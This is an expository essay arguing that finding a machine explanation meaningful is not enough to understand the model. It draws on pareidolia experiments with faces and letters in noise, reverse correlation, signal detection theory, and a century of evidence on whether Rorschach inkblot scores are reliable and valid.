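# Pareidolia, Rorschach inkblots and the understanding of machine explanations

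## The claim and the terms it uses

Pareidolia is the perception of a definite, meaningful thing, often a face, in a vague or random pattern. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's glossary entry *Pareidolia* gives smiling electrical outlets and the man in the moon as examples. Pareidolia is a form of apophenia, the wider tendency to perceive meaningful connections between unrelated things. Apophenia also includes believing in lucky numbers and seeing messages in coincidences. The Rorschach test tries to make use of pareidolia. A psychologist shows someone inkblots, asks what they might be, and treats the answers as evidence about the person rather than the ink. Psychologists have disputed for a century how good that evidence is.

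Pareidolia and Rorschach inkblots both bear on the question of whether a reader who finds a machine explanation meaningful has understood the machine. A machine explanation is whatever an AI system, or a tool for analysing it, produces to account for the system's behaviour. People who want to know why a neural network behaved as it did have to rely on such explanations because nobody writes out the rules it follows. An explanation usually consists of symbols, meaning words, pictures or marks that a reader takes to stand for something. Examples include a heatmap that colours the important parts of a photograph and a caption on some internal part of the network. Researchers hope to use these explanations to predict and control models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among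 the risks of this research.

### A feature with an obvious name

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) gives a good test case from photographs of birds. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features at a time. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the model's internal activity, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. Usage varies, though. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also lists parts of circuits among the things called features, and finds that the only common theme is that researchers can change them directly.

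People usually find out what a feature stands for by looking at the images on which it is most active. For one of the bird features, those images suggest pale tail feathers. A person who sees them can name the feature at once, and the name becomes its label, a symbol that someone attaches to a part of a model to say what that part responds to or does. Language models now do a lot of this naming too. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model captions for the patches of five strongly activating images, along with the feature's activity on each patch, and had it state the concept the images had in common.

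The person who said "pale tail feathers" knows something about the photographs, but may not know what the machine's feature represents. Gu and colleagues point out that the same photographs also fit a feature for the pose of the tail, for how prominent it is, or for being in flight, and looking at them longer does not settle which. They used an intervention, which means changing an internal part of a model to see what happens to its output. They turned the feature up and had a decoder, a network that draws a picture from the model's internal activity, redraw the photograph. The tail brightened toward white, so the name was close, though the person who gave it could not have known that from the photographs alone.

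Gu and colleagues also tested how useful a description is on its own. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI language model, a written description of a feature and two new photographs, and asked which photograph would activate the feature more. On one set of bird photographs, with features from the vision model DINOv3, it chose correctly 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 66.3% when given the most active images instead of the description, and 74.8% when also given the least active images and the redrawn ones. The researchers had picked hard pairs, which the vision model represented similarly overall but which differed strongly on the feature, so a description probably helps more with ordinary photographs. It still doesn't help much, given that the same language model had written the descriptions while looking at the most active images.

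### What the reader supplies

The closest thing to a starting point for this worry is a short position paper, *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017), which sorts AI systems by what they let a user see. An opaque system gives predictions without indicating how or why it made them, as when a company licenses out software but keeps the workings secret. An interpretable system lets the user study the mathematics that turns inputs into outputs. For instance, an analyst can compare the weights in a regression model to see which variables count for more. A comprehensible system produces symbols along with its output, mostly words but also visualisations, that let the user relate properties of the input to the result.

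Doran and colleagues state that a comprehensible system can be entirely opaque underneath, and for labels this is the most important part of their scheme. The user is "responsible for compiling and comprehending the symbols", and must rely on their own knowledge and intuition to do it. In the paper's example, the user takes the symbols as names of objects in a picture, then uses their own knowledge of factories to relate the objects as things often seen in one.

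How well this works depends on the reader. Some people will draw arbitrary relationships between the objects, while others will accept only relationships that meet much stricter assumptions. The paper therefore warns that leaving the explanation to human analysts can be dangerous, because analysts with different background knowledge may deduce different reasons for the model's decision. On this view, a comprehensible system lets people form explanations but does not provide them.

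The warning seems right, but disagreement is arguably less dangerous than unfounded agreement. When two analysts interpret the same symbols in incompatible ways, at least one of them is wrong, and they have a chance to notice. Most people would probably agree on the name for the pale tail feathers, but their agreement would mainly be evidence that they see alike, as it is when people agree that they see a man in the moon.

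Doran and colleagues propose adding a reasoning engine that would combine the emitted symbols with a knowledge base of how the concepts relate, and deduce an explanation from them, so that readers would no longer each come up with their own. But if the symbols misdescribed the system, the engine would reason from the same false premises as a person would.

Symbols without a mechanism can be good enough. The paper compares this to a doctor who explains a diagnosis to a patient through a few high-level indicators, but can sketch the technical line from symptoms to diagnosis for a colleague. The comparison is fair but limited. The patient's version is safe to rely on because somebody can produce the colleague's version, and often nobody can do that for a neural network.

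*Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes explainability, a property of a system, from causability, a property of a person. A system is explainable, in this technical sense, if it highlights the parts of its representations that contributed to a prediction. Causability is the degree to which an explanation gives a human expert the causal understanding a given task requires, effectively, efficiently and to the expert's satisfaction. A heatmap can therefore be technically correct without helping a doctor understand causes.

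Causability is harder to measure than to define. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) proposed a questionnaire of ten statements, which a user rates from 1 to 5; the score is the total divided by 50. One statement reads "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality." As an illustration, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated a well-known calculator of heart disease risk, giving that statement the top mark and the calculator 0.86 overall. No item on the questionnaire has an answer the user could get wrong. It records a sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something, which people can have without being able to predict or do anything new. The understanding that matters for a machine is the ability to say correctly what the model will do in new cases or after a change.

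### The argument in steps

The argument that leads from pareidolia to machine explanations belongs to no single author. It goes roughly like this:

1. People see definite, meaningful things in patterns that do not contain them.
2. So if a pattern calls up a symbol in someone's mind, that alone does not show that the pattern contains what the symbol names.
3. Labels, heatmaps and named concepts are symbols, and the reader has to make sense of them.
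4. So if a reader finds such an explanation meaningful, that alone does not show that the model computes or uses what the symbols name.
5. Understanding a model means being able to say correctly what it will do in new cases or after a change, and a label for something the model neither computes nor uses is no reliable help with that.
6. So finding an explanation meaningful is not enough for understanding the model.

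This modest conclusion is compatible with most labels being right, and it includes no estimate of how many are wrong. The six steps do not support a much stronger claim that is easily confused with it, that machine explanations are nothing but projection, meaning that they come more from the reader's expectations than from the thing being read. The bird feature counts against that claim, since the tail did turn white. Even the modest conclusion needs a defence, because a trained network, unlike a cloud, has learned from real photographs. Psychologists have tested the opening premise with pictures of pure noise.

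*AI and Semantic Pareidolia* (Floridi, 2025) uses the term "semantic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in a chatbot. Whether a chatbot has consciousness and emotions is a different question from whether a label fits its workings.

### Reader, input and mechanism

Much confusion comes from calling a label "meaningful" without saying what it is supposed to relate to. A label can relate to the reader, the input and the mechanism, and success with one does not guarantee success with another.

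A label relates to **the reader** if it means something to the person who reads it. "Pale tail feathers" clearly meets this condition, but "Dimension 4443" does not, even though Gu and colleagues found that turning up that feature produced more green herbs in the redrawn pictures. They also remark that many features are hard for people to describe at all, so a feature can have a consistent effect in a model without anyone having a good word for it.

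A label matches the input if it correctly describes what is in the images or text that activate the feature. A label can mean a lot to the reader and still fail to do this. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives an example from GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. An artificial image, optimised to activate one neuron as strongly as possible, seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes and downward curves. When the researchers generated a more varied set of images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. Real photographs that activated the neuron broadly supported this. One of them showed a spoon that was similar to dog fur in texture and colour.

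*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many features whose automated labels did not match their behaviour. The mismatch was either in what activated the feature or in the effect of steering, which means turning a feature up or down to change what the model does.

To score how well a label fits the input, Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model predict, from only the label and the patch captions, how active the feature would be on each patch, then correlated the predictions with the real activity. They used five strongly activating images that had not been used to choose the label, plus five random ones. This test catches labels like "dog's head" if the sample includes a spoon. It is much worse at distinguishing properties that usually occur together. If nearly every bird with a visible pale tail is also in flight, "in flight" and "pale tail" will both score well.

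A label fits the mechanism if it describes what the model computes or uses. A label that fits the input may not do this, because several descriptions can be true of the same photographs while the feature's activity depends on only one of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for information inside the network, between information that a system represents, in the sense that a researcher can read it off the internal activity, and information that the system uses to produce its behaviour. Its example comes from human vision, where researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise.

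Interventions help with this, but only up to a point. Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a part matters to some behaviour from showing what the part does. When experimenters briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down immediately, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird later recovers its song. Someone who had done only the first experiment might well have concluded that the region produces the song, when the sudden silencing had actually disrupted circuits downstream.

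The bird feature is a partial success by this standard. Turning it up whitened the tail in the redrawn picture, which is decent evidence about what the feature stands for. This does not show that the model relies on the feature to tell one species from another, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that changing features at this level often does not connect directly to the model's predictions. When they altered single features of this kind, the feature's response moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The method also still depends on a person to look at the redrawn picture and say what has changed.

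The other main way to check how a label relates to the mechanism is to use a null model, a comparison system that researchers know lacks what the explanation describes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They ran the standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons, and it identified brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. For a neural network, the simplest equivalent is a network of the same design with random weights, but researchers can also reset a single block of the trained network, shuffle the labels in the data, or use a copy from partway through training. If a method produces equally convincing labels for the random network, how convincing they are is no evidence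 that the trained network has learned what they describe. The paper calls this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can pass it and fit the trained network equally well.

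## Experiments on seeing faces and letters in noise

Psychologists use visual noise, meaning images generated by a random process, to test whether people see things in patterns that do not contain them. Noise is a cleaner test than an electrical outlet, which really does have two slots above a hole. Nobody put a face in the noise, so if people report one, the report must come from chance resemblances, their own expectations, or both.

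### Faces reported in pure noise

The best-known experiment is described in *Seeing Jesus in toast* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2014). Twenty adults in a brain scanner looked for faces in one task and for letters in another. After training on images that did contain faces or letters, they saw only noise, but they still reported faces in 34% of the images and letters in 38%, according to CBS News at the time. People varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 and 18 percentage points, according to a poster on the work, *The neural correlates of illusory face perception* (Feng, Liu and colleagues). *No common factor for illusory percepts* (Lhotka, Ischebeck and colleagues, 2023), which reused the noise images, says they were the same in both tasks, so whether people saw faces or letters depended on what they were looking for.

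The scans suggest that people did more than press a button when they reported a face. Feng and colleagues checked seven brain regions for extra activity when people reported a target. The size of this effect depended on whether people were looking for faces or letters in only one region, the right fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to most other objects. But the same area becomes active when people imagine a face, so the scans cannot separate seeing a face from thinking of one. The result also varies between people. *Illusory face detection in pure noise images* scanned nine people on a similar task, and face-selective areas responded in only four of them.

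Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Faces in the mist*, ran this kind of task outside the scanner with 699 students. Each image stayed on screen for at most 600 milliseconds. In the first face experiment, students wrongly reported a face in 5% of the noise images when half the images contained an easily detected face, and in 6% when half contained a harder one. After the researchers stopped including faces, this rose to 29% in the next block and 39% in the main part of the experiment. These averages exclude the quarter of participants who did badly on the easy faces or reported almost nothing in the noise. With everyone included, the figure for the main part was 32%.

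The same process generated the noise throughout, so it had not become more face-like. But the real faces had disappeared, and the researchers had told students that the task would get very hard and that they should report a face about half the time. Once students stopped seeing obvious faces, they could follow that instruction only by accepting weaker resemblances. Still, when the researchers questioned them afterwards, the vast majority were convinced that some of the images had contained targets.

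It is hard to tell from this whether expectation changed what the students saw or only what they were willing to say. *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* argues that experiments claiming to show that thought alters sight share a recurring set of pitfalls, and that none supports that conclusion until it addresses them. The instruction to say "face" half the time is an obvious candidate. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* removed this pressure and replaced the still images with continuously changing noise. People with vivid mental imagery still experienced faces. Those most prone to doing so were also less confident about the real images they saw, and the paper hypothesizes that they are worse at telling what they imagine from what is in front of them. Response pressure therefore probably explains some of the 34%, but not all of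 it.

### Recovering the shape the reader had in mind

People's answers to noise also contain information about what they were looking for. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed people white noise, in which every pixel varies independently of its neighbours. Observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in the other. They were told in words what to detect but, unlike the students in the later experiments, had no training pictures. Gosselin and Schyns then used the answers to draw the S and the smile.

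The method is called reverse correlation, and in its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Generate a large number of noise images.
2. Tell the observer what to look for, show the images one at a time, and record each "yes" or "no".
3. Sort the images into an accepted pile and a rejected pile.
4. Average each pile, pixel by pixel.
5. Subtract the rejected average from the accepted one. The resulting picture is a classification image.

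Suppose each pixel is black or white with equal probability. By chance, some images have slightly more black pixels than others along the path of an S. An observer with an S in mind thinks those images look slightly more like one and accepts them slightly more often. A pixel on the S might then be black in 52% of the accepted images and 48% of the rejected ones, while a pixel elsewhere is black in half of each. Nobody could see this difference in a single image, but in the average of each group, the pixels off the S form an even grey and the S is visible.

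With those invented figures, a pixel on the S would stand out from its chance variation by three standard errors only after about 5,600 accepted images. This is why such experiments need so many trials. Gosselin and Schyns relied on a few observers who came back for several sessions, while Rieth and colleagues showed each student only 480 images and combined the answers of hundreds of students.

Psychologists more often use a version with real pictures in it, which *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) sets out. The experimenter adds noise to pictures of two classes, A and B, such as male and female faces, and learns from the observer's mistakes. If μ(A,B) is the average of the images that belonged to A but that the observer called B, then the estimated template is

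[μ(A,A) + μ(B,A)] − [μ(A,B) + μ(B,B)],

which is everything the observer called A minus everything the observer called B. To predict the answer to a new image, one multiplies it by the template pixel by pixel and adds up the results. With pure noise there are no true classes, and the formula reduces to accepted minus rejected.

A classification image reflects the shape the participant had in mind, so two people who look for different shapes in the same noise will produce different images. cogsci.nl describes a 2012 experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns that recovered reasonably clear face outlines from noise, one for each of five participants. Each outline must have come from the participant, since the noise images had no face in common.

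A weakness of the method is that the shape has to stay in one place. In the first experiment by Rieth and colleagues, the classification image for faces was a scatter of dark patches with no obvious structure, although it differed reliably from what random answering would give. For letters, it was a dark patch in the centre. The researchers attribute the scatter to students seeing faces in different parts of the images, since adding up displaced faces blurs them. The data also cannot rule out that each student kept expecting a face in one region, and that this region differed between students. When the researchers added an oval to every image to show where a face would have to be, the classification image had dark areas roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth should be.

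A recovered S does not prove that the observer saw an S, because software can produce the same effect. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) studied the programs that biologists use to find molecules in very noisy electron microscope images. One common method compares each patch of the image with a template of the expected molecule and keeps the patches that match best. They gave such a program templates of a ribosome and of an enzyme, then ran it on pure noise. It picked out 200,000 patches, and when a standard program sorted and averaged them, the averages closely resembled the templates. In a three-dimensional version, the reconstruction had a correlation of 0.9 with the enzyme used as the template.

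The program has no experience of seeing anything, but the template can be recovered from its choices because it selects the patches that resemble the template. Reverse correlation therefore shows that people's answers depend on a template. The evidence that people also experienced seeing something is their own testimony, which was emphatic in Gosselin and Schyns's experiments.

### When reporting a face makes sense

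False reports of faces don't have to mean that anything has gone wrong. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, says when an observer should report a face. There are two possible mistakes, a false alarm (reporting a face that isn't there) and a miss (failing to report one that is). Answering "yes" has an expected cost of P(no face | image) × cost of a false alarm. Answering "no" has an expected cost of P(face | image) × cost of a miss. The observer should say "yes" when that is the cheaper answer. By Bayes' rule, this happens when

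P(image | face) / P(image | no face) > [P(no face) / P(face)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable this image would be if a face were present than if none were. The right side is a threshold that depends only on the observer's expectations and priorities.

Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. If an observer expects a face in half of the images, the threshold is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, so the observer should report a face even when the image is up to four times as probable without one. If a second observer expects a face once in a hundred images, the threshold is 99 × 1/4, or about 25, so the image must be about 25 times as probable with a face as without one. When an image has a likelihood ratio of 1, only the first observer should report a face.

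This also helps to explain the jump from 6% to 29%. When the faces were easy to see, not seeing one was strong evidence that the image contained none, so the image's likelihood ratio was close to zero. Once students expected faces too faint to make out, not seeing one was very weak evidence, and the ratio for an ordinary noise image rose towards 1. Because they had also heard that about half the images should get a "face" answer, "face" was a reasonable guess even for pure noise.

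The rule makes it difficult to infer what an observer expects from their answers, because it depends only on the product of their expectations and how bad they consider each kind of error. Someone who says "face" too often may expect too many faces or may be too worried about missing one. *Overly Strong Priors for Socially Meaningful Visual Signals* fitted a Bayesian model to people's answers on 40 images with a face and 60 without, to estimate how strongly each person expected faces. It found stronger expectations in healthy people who were more prone to psychosis. The same pattern of answers could arise if these people were instead more worried about missing a face.

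Lhotka and colleagues found something similar in 82 healthy adults. Those who reported seeing more in noise and in photographs of clouds, woods and objects also tended to report more delusion-like ideas. The researchers found no link to how participants saw ambiguous figures, such as the drawing that can be a vase or two profiles, so they doubt that a single general susceptibility to illusions explains all of these perceptions. A correlation across 82 people is also much too weak a basis for judging any one person, which is what users of inkblots set out to do.

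### What makes a pattern suggestive

Besides expectation, the pattern itself matters, and some patterns evoke images much more readily than others. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) asked 14 people to count the faces in noise images at nine levels of detail. They told participants that there were no correct answers and that any kind of face counted, human or animal. People reported the most faces at intermediate levels of detail and few in the smoothest or most finely detailed images. They still spent time on the finest images, so they had not simply given up.

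One of the paper's two models gives a good idea of why there should be a peak. Suppose that a face needs four features, two eyes, a nose and a mouth, each in its own region of the image. Features of each of the four kinds turn up at random, at an average rate of λ per region. A region looks right if it contains exactly one feature of the correct kind, which has probability λe^(−λ), and none of the three wrong kinds, which has probability e^(−3λ). All four regions have to look right at once, so the probability of a face is

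(λe^(−4λ))^4 = λ^4 e^(−16λ).

This probability is largest at λ = 1/4, when a region contains an average of one feature, counting all kinds, and is then about 7 in 100,000. At a fifth of that rate, there are rarely enough features to make a face, so it is about 25 times lower. At four times the λ = 1/4 rate, a face almost always has an extra feature in the wrong place, so the probability is more than 600 times lower than at λ = 1/4.

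Rorschach's inkblots also vary in how much people see in them. Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing shapes in seemingly random spatial patterns*, measured the roughness of the blots' edges by their fractal dimension, D. To find D, they covered an edge with a grid of squares, counted the squares that contained part of it, and repeated this with progressively smaller squares. If halving the width of the squares doubles the count, the edge is a smooth line and D is 1. For Blot Five, halving the width multiplies the count by about 2.35, so D is 1.23. An edge so convoluted that it filled the page would have a D of 2.

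The five black blots have D values between 1.11 and 1.23, and people saw more in those with lower values. This held in an old catalogue of responses from 1,050 young people, and in separate records from 158 adults and patients that counted responses per person. Five blots are very few to base a trend on, and they differ in other ways, such as shading. So the researchers also showed 23 students computer-made fractals that differed only in D and in the random seed. The number of shapes the students reported again depended on D and was highest for patterns with low values, though the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.03).

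Both this study and the one by Hamilton and colleagues found that fine detail hinders pareidolia. People saw most in the simpler blots and fractals here, while Hamilton and colleagues found a peak at medium complexity. The two results can be compatible because a fractal with a low D still has some detail at every scale, whereas the smoothest noise images contain only a few large blobs.

How suggestive a pattern is can therefore be a property of the pattern itself. Taylor and colleagues say explicitly that their analysis does not address which thing a person sees in it. Over a thousand people produced up to 300 different readings of a single blot.

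### Objects with a face-like layout

An electrical outlet, unlike noise, has a layout in common with a face. A viewer who notices this resemblance is right about the layout, but would be mistaken to think that the outlet is looking at them.

*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* sets out two explanations of why objects like this look like faces. One is that people actively interpret ambiguous input, which requires looking straight at it and paying attention. The other is that the brain has a fast, oversensitive face detector, which should work without a direct look. The study found an advantage in peripheral vision, which supports the second explanation. Evidence about timing also supports it. Wardle and colleagues recorded brain activity over time as people viewed such objects, and Hamilton and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the illusion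 is rapid and not a late reinterpretation. In Wardle's account, the brain has a broadly tuned mechanism that favours sensitivity over selectivity.

Taubert and colleagues showed in 2017 that rhesus macaques, much like people, look longer at images of face-like objects than at comparable images without the resemblance. This counts against the idea that seeing a face in an object requires language or culture, though it doesn't establish that the monkeys experience a face.

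*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* measured the activity of single face cells, neurons that respond strongly to faces, in eight macaques. The monkeys saw 100 face-like objects and 100 objects of the same kinds that did not look like faces. The researchers also cut the images into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the parts but destroyed the layout. A person sees a face in these objects because of the layout, but the cells' responses depended more on the parts, so the name "face cell" describes the mechanism only loosely.

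Researchers have not settled how much of the brain's machinery for real faces also responds to face-like objects. Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues (2025) described this as unclear in *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* and studied it with electrodes inside the human brain. *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* (2026) proposes that pareidolia involves more than a single face detector, including people's tendency to complete fragments into whole objects and their stored knowledge of what things are.

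Whether a detector finds a face in an object also depends on what it has learned. Hamilton and colleagues collected five thousand photographs of face-like objects and ran RetinaFace, a leading face detector, on them. When trained only on human faces, it missed most of the face-like objects. Its average precision, a score that reflects both how many faces a detector finds and how many of its detections are right, was 9.8% in one version and 3.6% in another. Further training on animal faces raised the scores to 16.7% and 15.4%, and training on face-like objects raised them to 33.9% and 27.1%. Hamilton and colleagues write that animal faces closed about half of the gap between training on human faces only and training on face-like objects. This is true of the weaker version, but in the other, animal faces closed less than a third of the gap.

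The researchers also aligned and averaged the face-like objects, and the average has surprisingly clear eyes, a nose and a mouth. This does not prove that the layout is in the objects, because the same annotator chose all the pictures for looking like faces, and choosing and averaging can produce a face from pure noise as well. Better evidence comes from viewers who had no part in choosing the pictures, such as Taubert's macaques, or from the detector that found more of these faces after it was shown only animals. No such independent check could succeed for the S in white noise, because a second viewer with a different letter in mind would have no reason to accept the same images.

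### Whether evolution set the costs

A popular explanation for all this is that natural selection shaped how the decision rule weighs false alarms against misses. *Face pareidolia and its neural mechanism* (2018), a review, gives the usual version, that the benefits of finding faces quickly far outweigh the harm of mistaking an object for one. Foster and Kokko made a simple mathematical model of a more general form of the idea in 2008. The website escepticos.es explains it with animals that run for cover when they hear a noise that makes predators harder to hear. If running takes little effort and being caught is fatal, selection can favour the habit, which may then persist after the danger has gone.

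This hypothesis is plausible, and it fits the results from monkeys and reports of the illusion in ten-month-old infants. There is little evidence about how harmful the errors were, though. Nobody has measured how much a missed face harmed an ancestor, and since the rule multiplies harms by expectations, almost any rate of false alarms will fit some assumed level of harm. Broad experience can also produce some of the false alarms. RetinaFace found more faces in objects after it had learned from animals, without any increase in the penalty for a miss. Hamilton and colleagues read that result as support for an evolutionary explanation, in which our ancestors needed to spot animals as well as people, but a lifetime of looking at animals might have the same effect.

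The letters are a bigger problem for explaining the noise experiments by an inherited bias towards faces. People in the 2014 experiment reported letters in noise at least as often as faces, and writing is far too recent for humans to have evolved a letter detector. An inherited bias might well explain why someone who isn't thinking about faces sees one in an electrical outlet. But in the noise experiment, a few minutes of training and an instruction were enough to get people to report faces or letters.

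## A century of evidence on reading inkblots

If what people see in noise depends partly on what they bring to it, a psychologist might hope to learn about people from what they see. Hermann Rorschach, a Swiss psychiatrist, tried this with inkblots. He studied about 300 patients and 100 other people, chose ten blots from several hundred he had made, and published the results in 1921 as *Psychodiagnostik*. He meant the blots to help diagnose schizophrenia and doubted that they would work as a general test of personality. After he died in 1922, other psychologists turned them into a general personality test.

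The Rorschach became one of the most popular tests in psychology. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) cites an estimate of six million Rorschach tests a year. According to The New York Review of Books, the test was used by roughly a third of the psychologists who evaluated parents in custody cases, criminals facing sentencing or parole, and children who might have been abused. Decisions in these cases could therefore depend on whether psychologists read the answers correctly.

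### How the test works

Five of the ten cards are black and white and five have colour. The examiner hands them to the person one at a time, asks what each might be, and writes down everything the person says. The examiner then goes through the cards again to find out where the person saw each thing and what made the blot look like it. Scoring and interpreting the answers usually takes another hour and a half to two hours.

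For decades, examiners scored the answers in several different ways, and some used no system at all. In 1974, the American psychologist John Exner published the Comprehensive System, which became the most common method in the United States and is the subject of most of the evidence. A coder who uses it records, among other things:

- location, or whether the person used the whole blot (W), a commonly chosen part (D), an unusual part (Dd) or the white space (S)
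- determinants, the aspects of the blot that prompted the answer, such as form, colour, shading or a sense of movement
- form quality, or how well the answer fits the shape of the blot, which coders judge mostly by how often other people give it
- content, such as a human, an animal, clothing or food

Suppose someone looks at the first card and says, "It's a bat. The whole thing. Those are the wings, and it's flying." The coder records the location as W, the determinants as form and movement, and the content as an animal. Many people see a bat in this card, so the coder marks the answer as popular and as a good fit to the blot. If the person had said that the white gaps looked like a ghost's eyes, the coder would have recorded S.

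An interpreter turns these codes into claims about personality by treating their totals as signs. On one traditional reading, many W answers indicate a motivation to engage with the world, and many S answers indicate an oppositional person.

The usual justification for this step is the projective hypothesis, which holds that people project aspects of their personality onto an ambiguous picture when they make sense of it, so an interpreter can infer their personality from their answers. Freud thought of projection as unconsciously attributing one's own bad traits to other people, and Lilienfeld and colleagues note that laboratory studies give this idea little support. But the test requires only that people's personalities, needs and experiences influence how they interpret ambiguous things, which is relatively uncontroversial. Exner thought of the test mainly as a measure of perception.

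Inferring personality from an answer is difficult because many other things influence what people say. Someone who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something morbid as someone who gives 14. In one study of psychiatric patients, the number of answers correlated with various scores in Exner's system at between .25 and .60. Culture also affects answers. French people often see a chameleon in the eighth card, an answer that coders normally class as unusual.

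### Agreement without validity

Psychologists have to check any such score for interrater reliability, which is whether different coders give the same answer the same code, and for validity, which is whether the score is associated with what it is supposed to indicate. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, two coders can easily agree that someone used the white space, but a 1993 review summarised by Lilienfeld and colleagues found no well-demonstrated relation between white-space answers and being oppositional or hostile.

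An even clearer case comes from the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about pictures of ambiguous social situations. Lilienfeld and two other colleagues scored such stories for how far the storyteller looked into the future. The coders agreed perfectly, with a reliability of 1.00, but the scores barely correlated with many measures of personality and mental illness, or even with other measures of how far people look ahead.

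Agreement on Rorschach scores is more mixed. Exner claimed a reliability of at least .85 for every score in his system. Acklin and colleagues checked this in 2000 by having two trained coders score the records of 20 patients and 20 nonpatients. The median reliability was in the low .80s, but individual scores ranged from about .20 to 1.00, and roughly half fell below .85. Every part of a standard intelligence test has a reliability of at least .90.

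Low agreement limits validity, because coders who disagree are adding noise. In the standard theory of tests, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability:

validity ≤ √reliability.

The Schizophrenia Index, one of Exner's scores, had reliabilities of .45 and .56 in the two groups, so its validity could be at most about .67 or .75. Yet it is one of the few Rorschach scores with decent evidence behind it, because it distinguishes psychotic patients from others. The score for looking into the future could have had a validity as high as 1, but its actual validity was roughly zero. Agreement between coders therefore limits how valid a score can be but doesn't guarantee that it is valid at all. The same is true when people agree on a name for a feature in an AI model.

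### Which scores hold up

Lilienfeld and colleagues counted a score as supported only if several rigorous studies by independent research groups had found it consistently related to a symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait. Most Rorschach scores did not meet this standard. For example, Exner wrote that high scores on his Depression Index correlated very highly with diagnoses of serious mood problems, but independent researchers usually found no significant relation to diagnoses of depression. Psychologists who already had other information about a patient almost never became more accurate when given the Rorschach results. In several studies they became less accurate, although it is unclear how many of these studies used Exner's system.

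The review also concluded that Exner's norms, the typical scores that examiners compare people with, made healthy people look ill. In a study of 123 Californians who were not patients, about one in six scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. More than a quarter saw a reflection in at least one blot, supposedly a rare sign of narcissism, though seeing a reflection seems fairly natural when the blots are symmetrical. Defenders of the test disagreed about the norms, pointing out that a newer sample of Exner's had produced much the same values as the old one, and that non-patients around the world looked only somewhat less healthy than his.

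Lilienfeld and colleagues found some support for the test. Across all the published studies, Rorschach scores had an average correlation of about .30 with the measures researchers compared them with. Focused reviews supported four scores: the Schizophrenia Index, which was part of Exner's system, and three scales from outside it, for disordered thinking, treatment prospects, and dependency.

Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013), in *The validity of individual Rorschach variables*, reviewed the 65 main scores in Exner's system one by one, because an average across scores can hide both excellent and useless ones. The average correlation was .27 with measures outside the person's own account, such as a diagnosis or an observer's rating, and .08 with what people reported about themselves. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 7% and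 less than 1% respectively.

Support for the individual scores varied a lot. Thirteen had excellent support, with correlations of at least .33, seventeen had good support, and ten had modest support. Thirteen had little or none, and another twelve had no relevant studies. Most of the best-supported scores were for perception and thinking.

Critics of the test accepted much of this. In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), Wood, Garb, Lilienfeld and colleagues agreed that there was compelling evidence for four categories of cognitive scores as measures of cognitive ability and disordered thinking. They endorsed using these scores in some settings and withdrew Garb's 1999 call for a moratorium on the test. But they suspected that publication bias, in which studies with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal, had inflated the results for four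 other scores. When they repeated the analyses with unpublished dissertations included, they got significantly lower correlations.

Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, replied that this reanalysis contained numerous errors and left out studies, and that many of the dissertations were poor. They also fairly pointed out that the critics were strict about coder agreement in other people's Rorschach research but had reported none for their own coding decisions. The suspicion of publication bias was also reasonable, though. When Lilienfeld and colleagues reviewed how well projective tests detected child sexual abuse, the published studies had found much larger effects than the unpublished ones.

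Two Rorschach researchers, Tibon Czopp and Zeligman, also objected to the 2013 review. They accepted its favourable verdicts but criticised its method when it led to unfavourable ones. In *On Conducting Construct Validity Meta-Analyses for the Rorschach*, Mihura and colleagues answered that the two had misunderstood how the review worked. Mihura and Meyer also helped develop R-PAS, a replacement for Exner's system that keeps only scores with empirical support. In *Introduction to R-PAS* (2018), they describe it as a response to the major criticisms of the old system.

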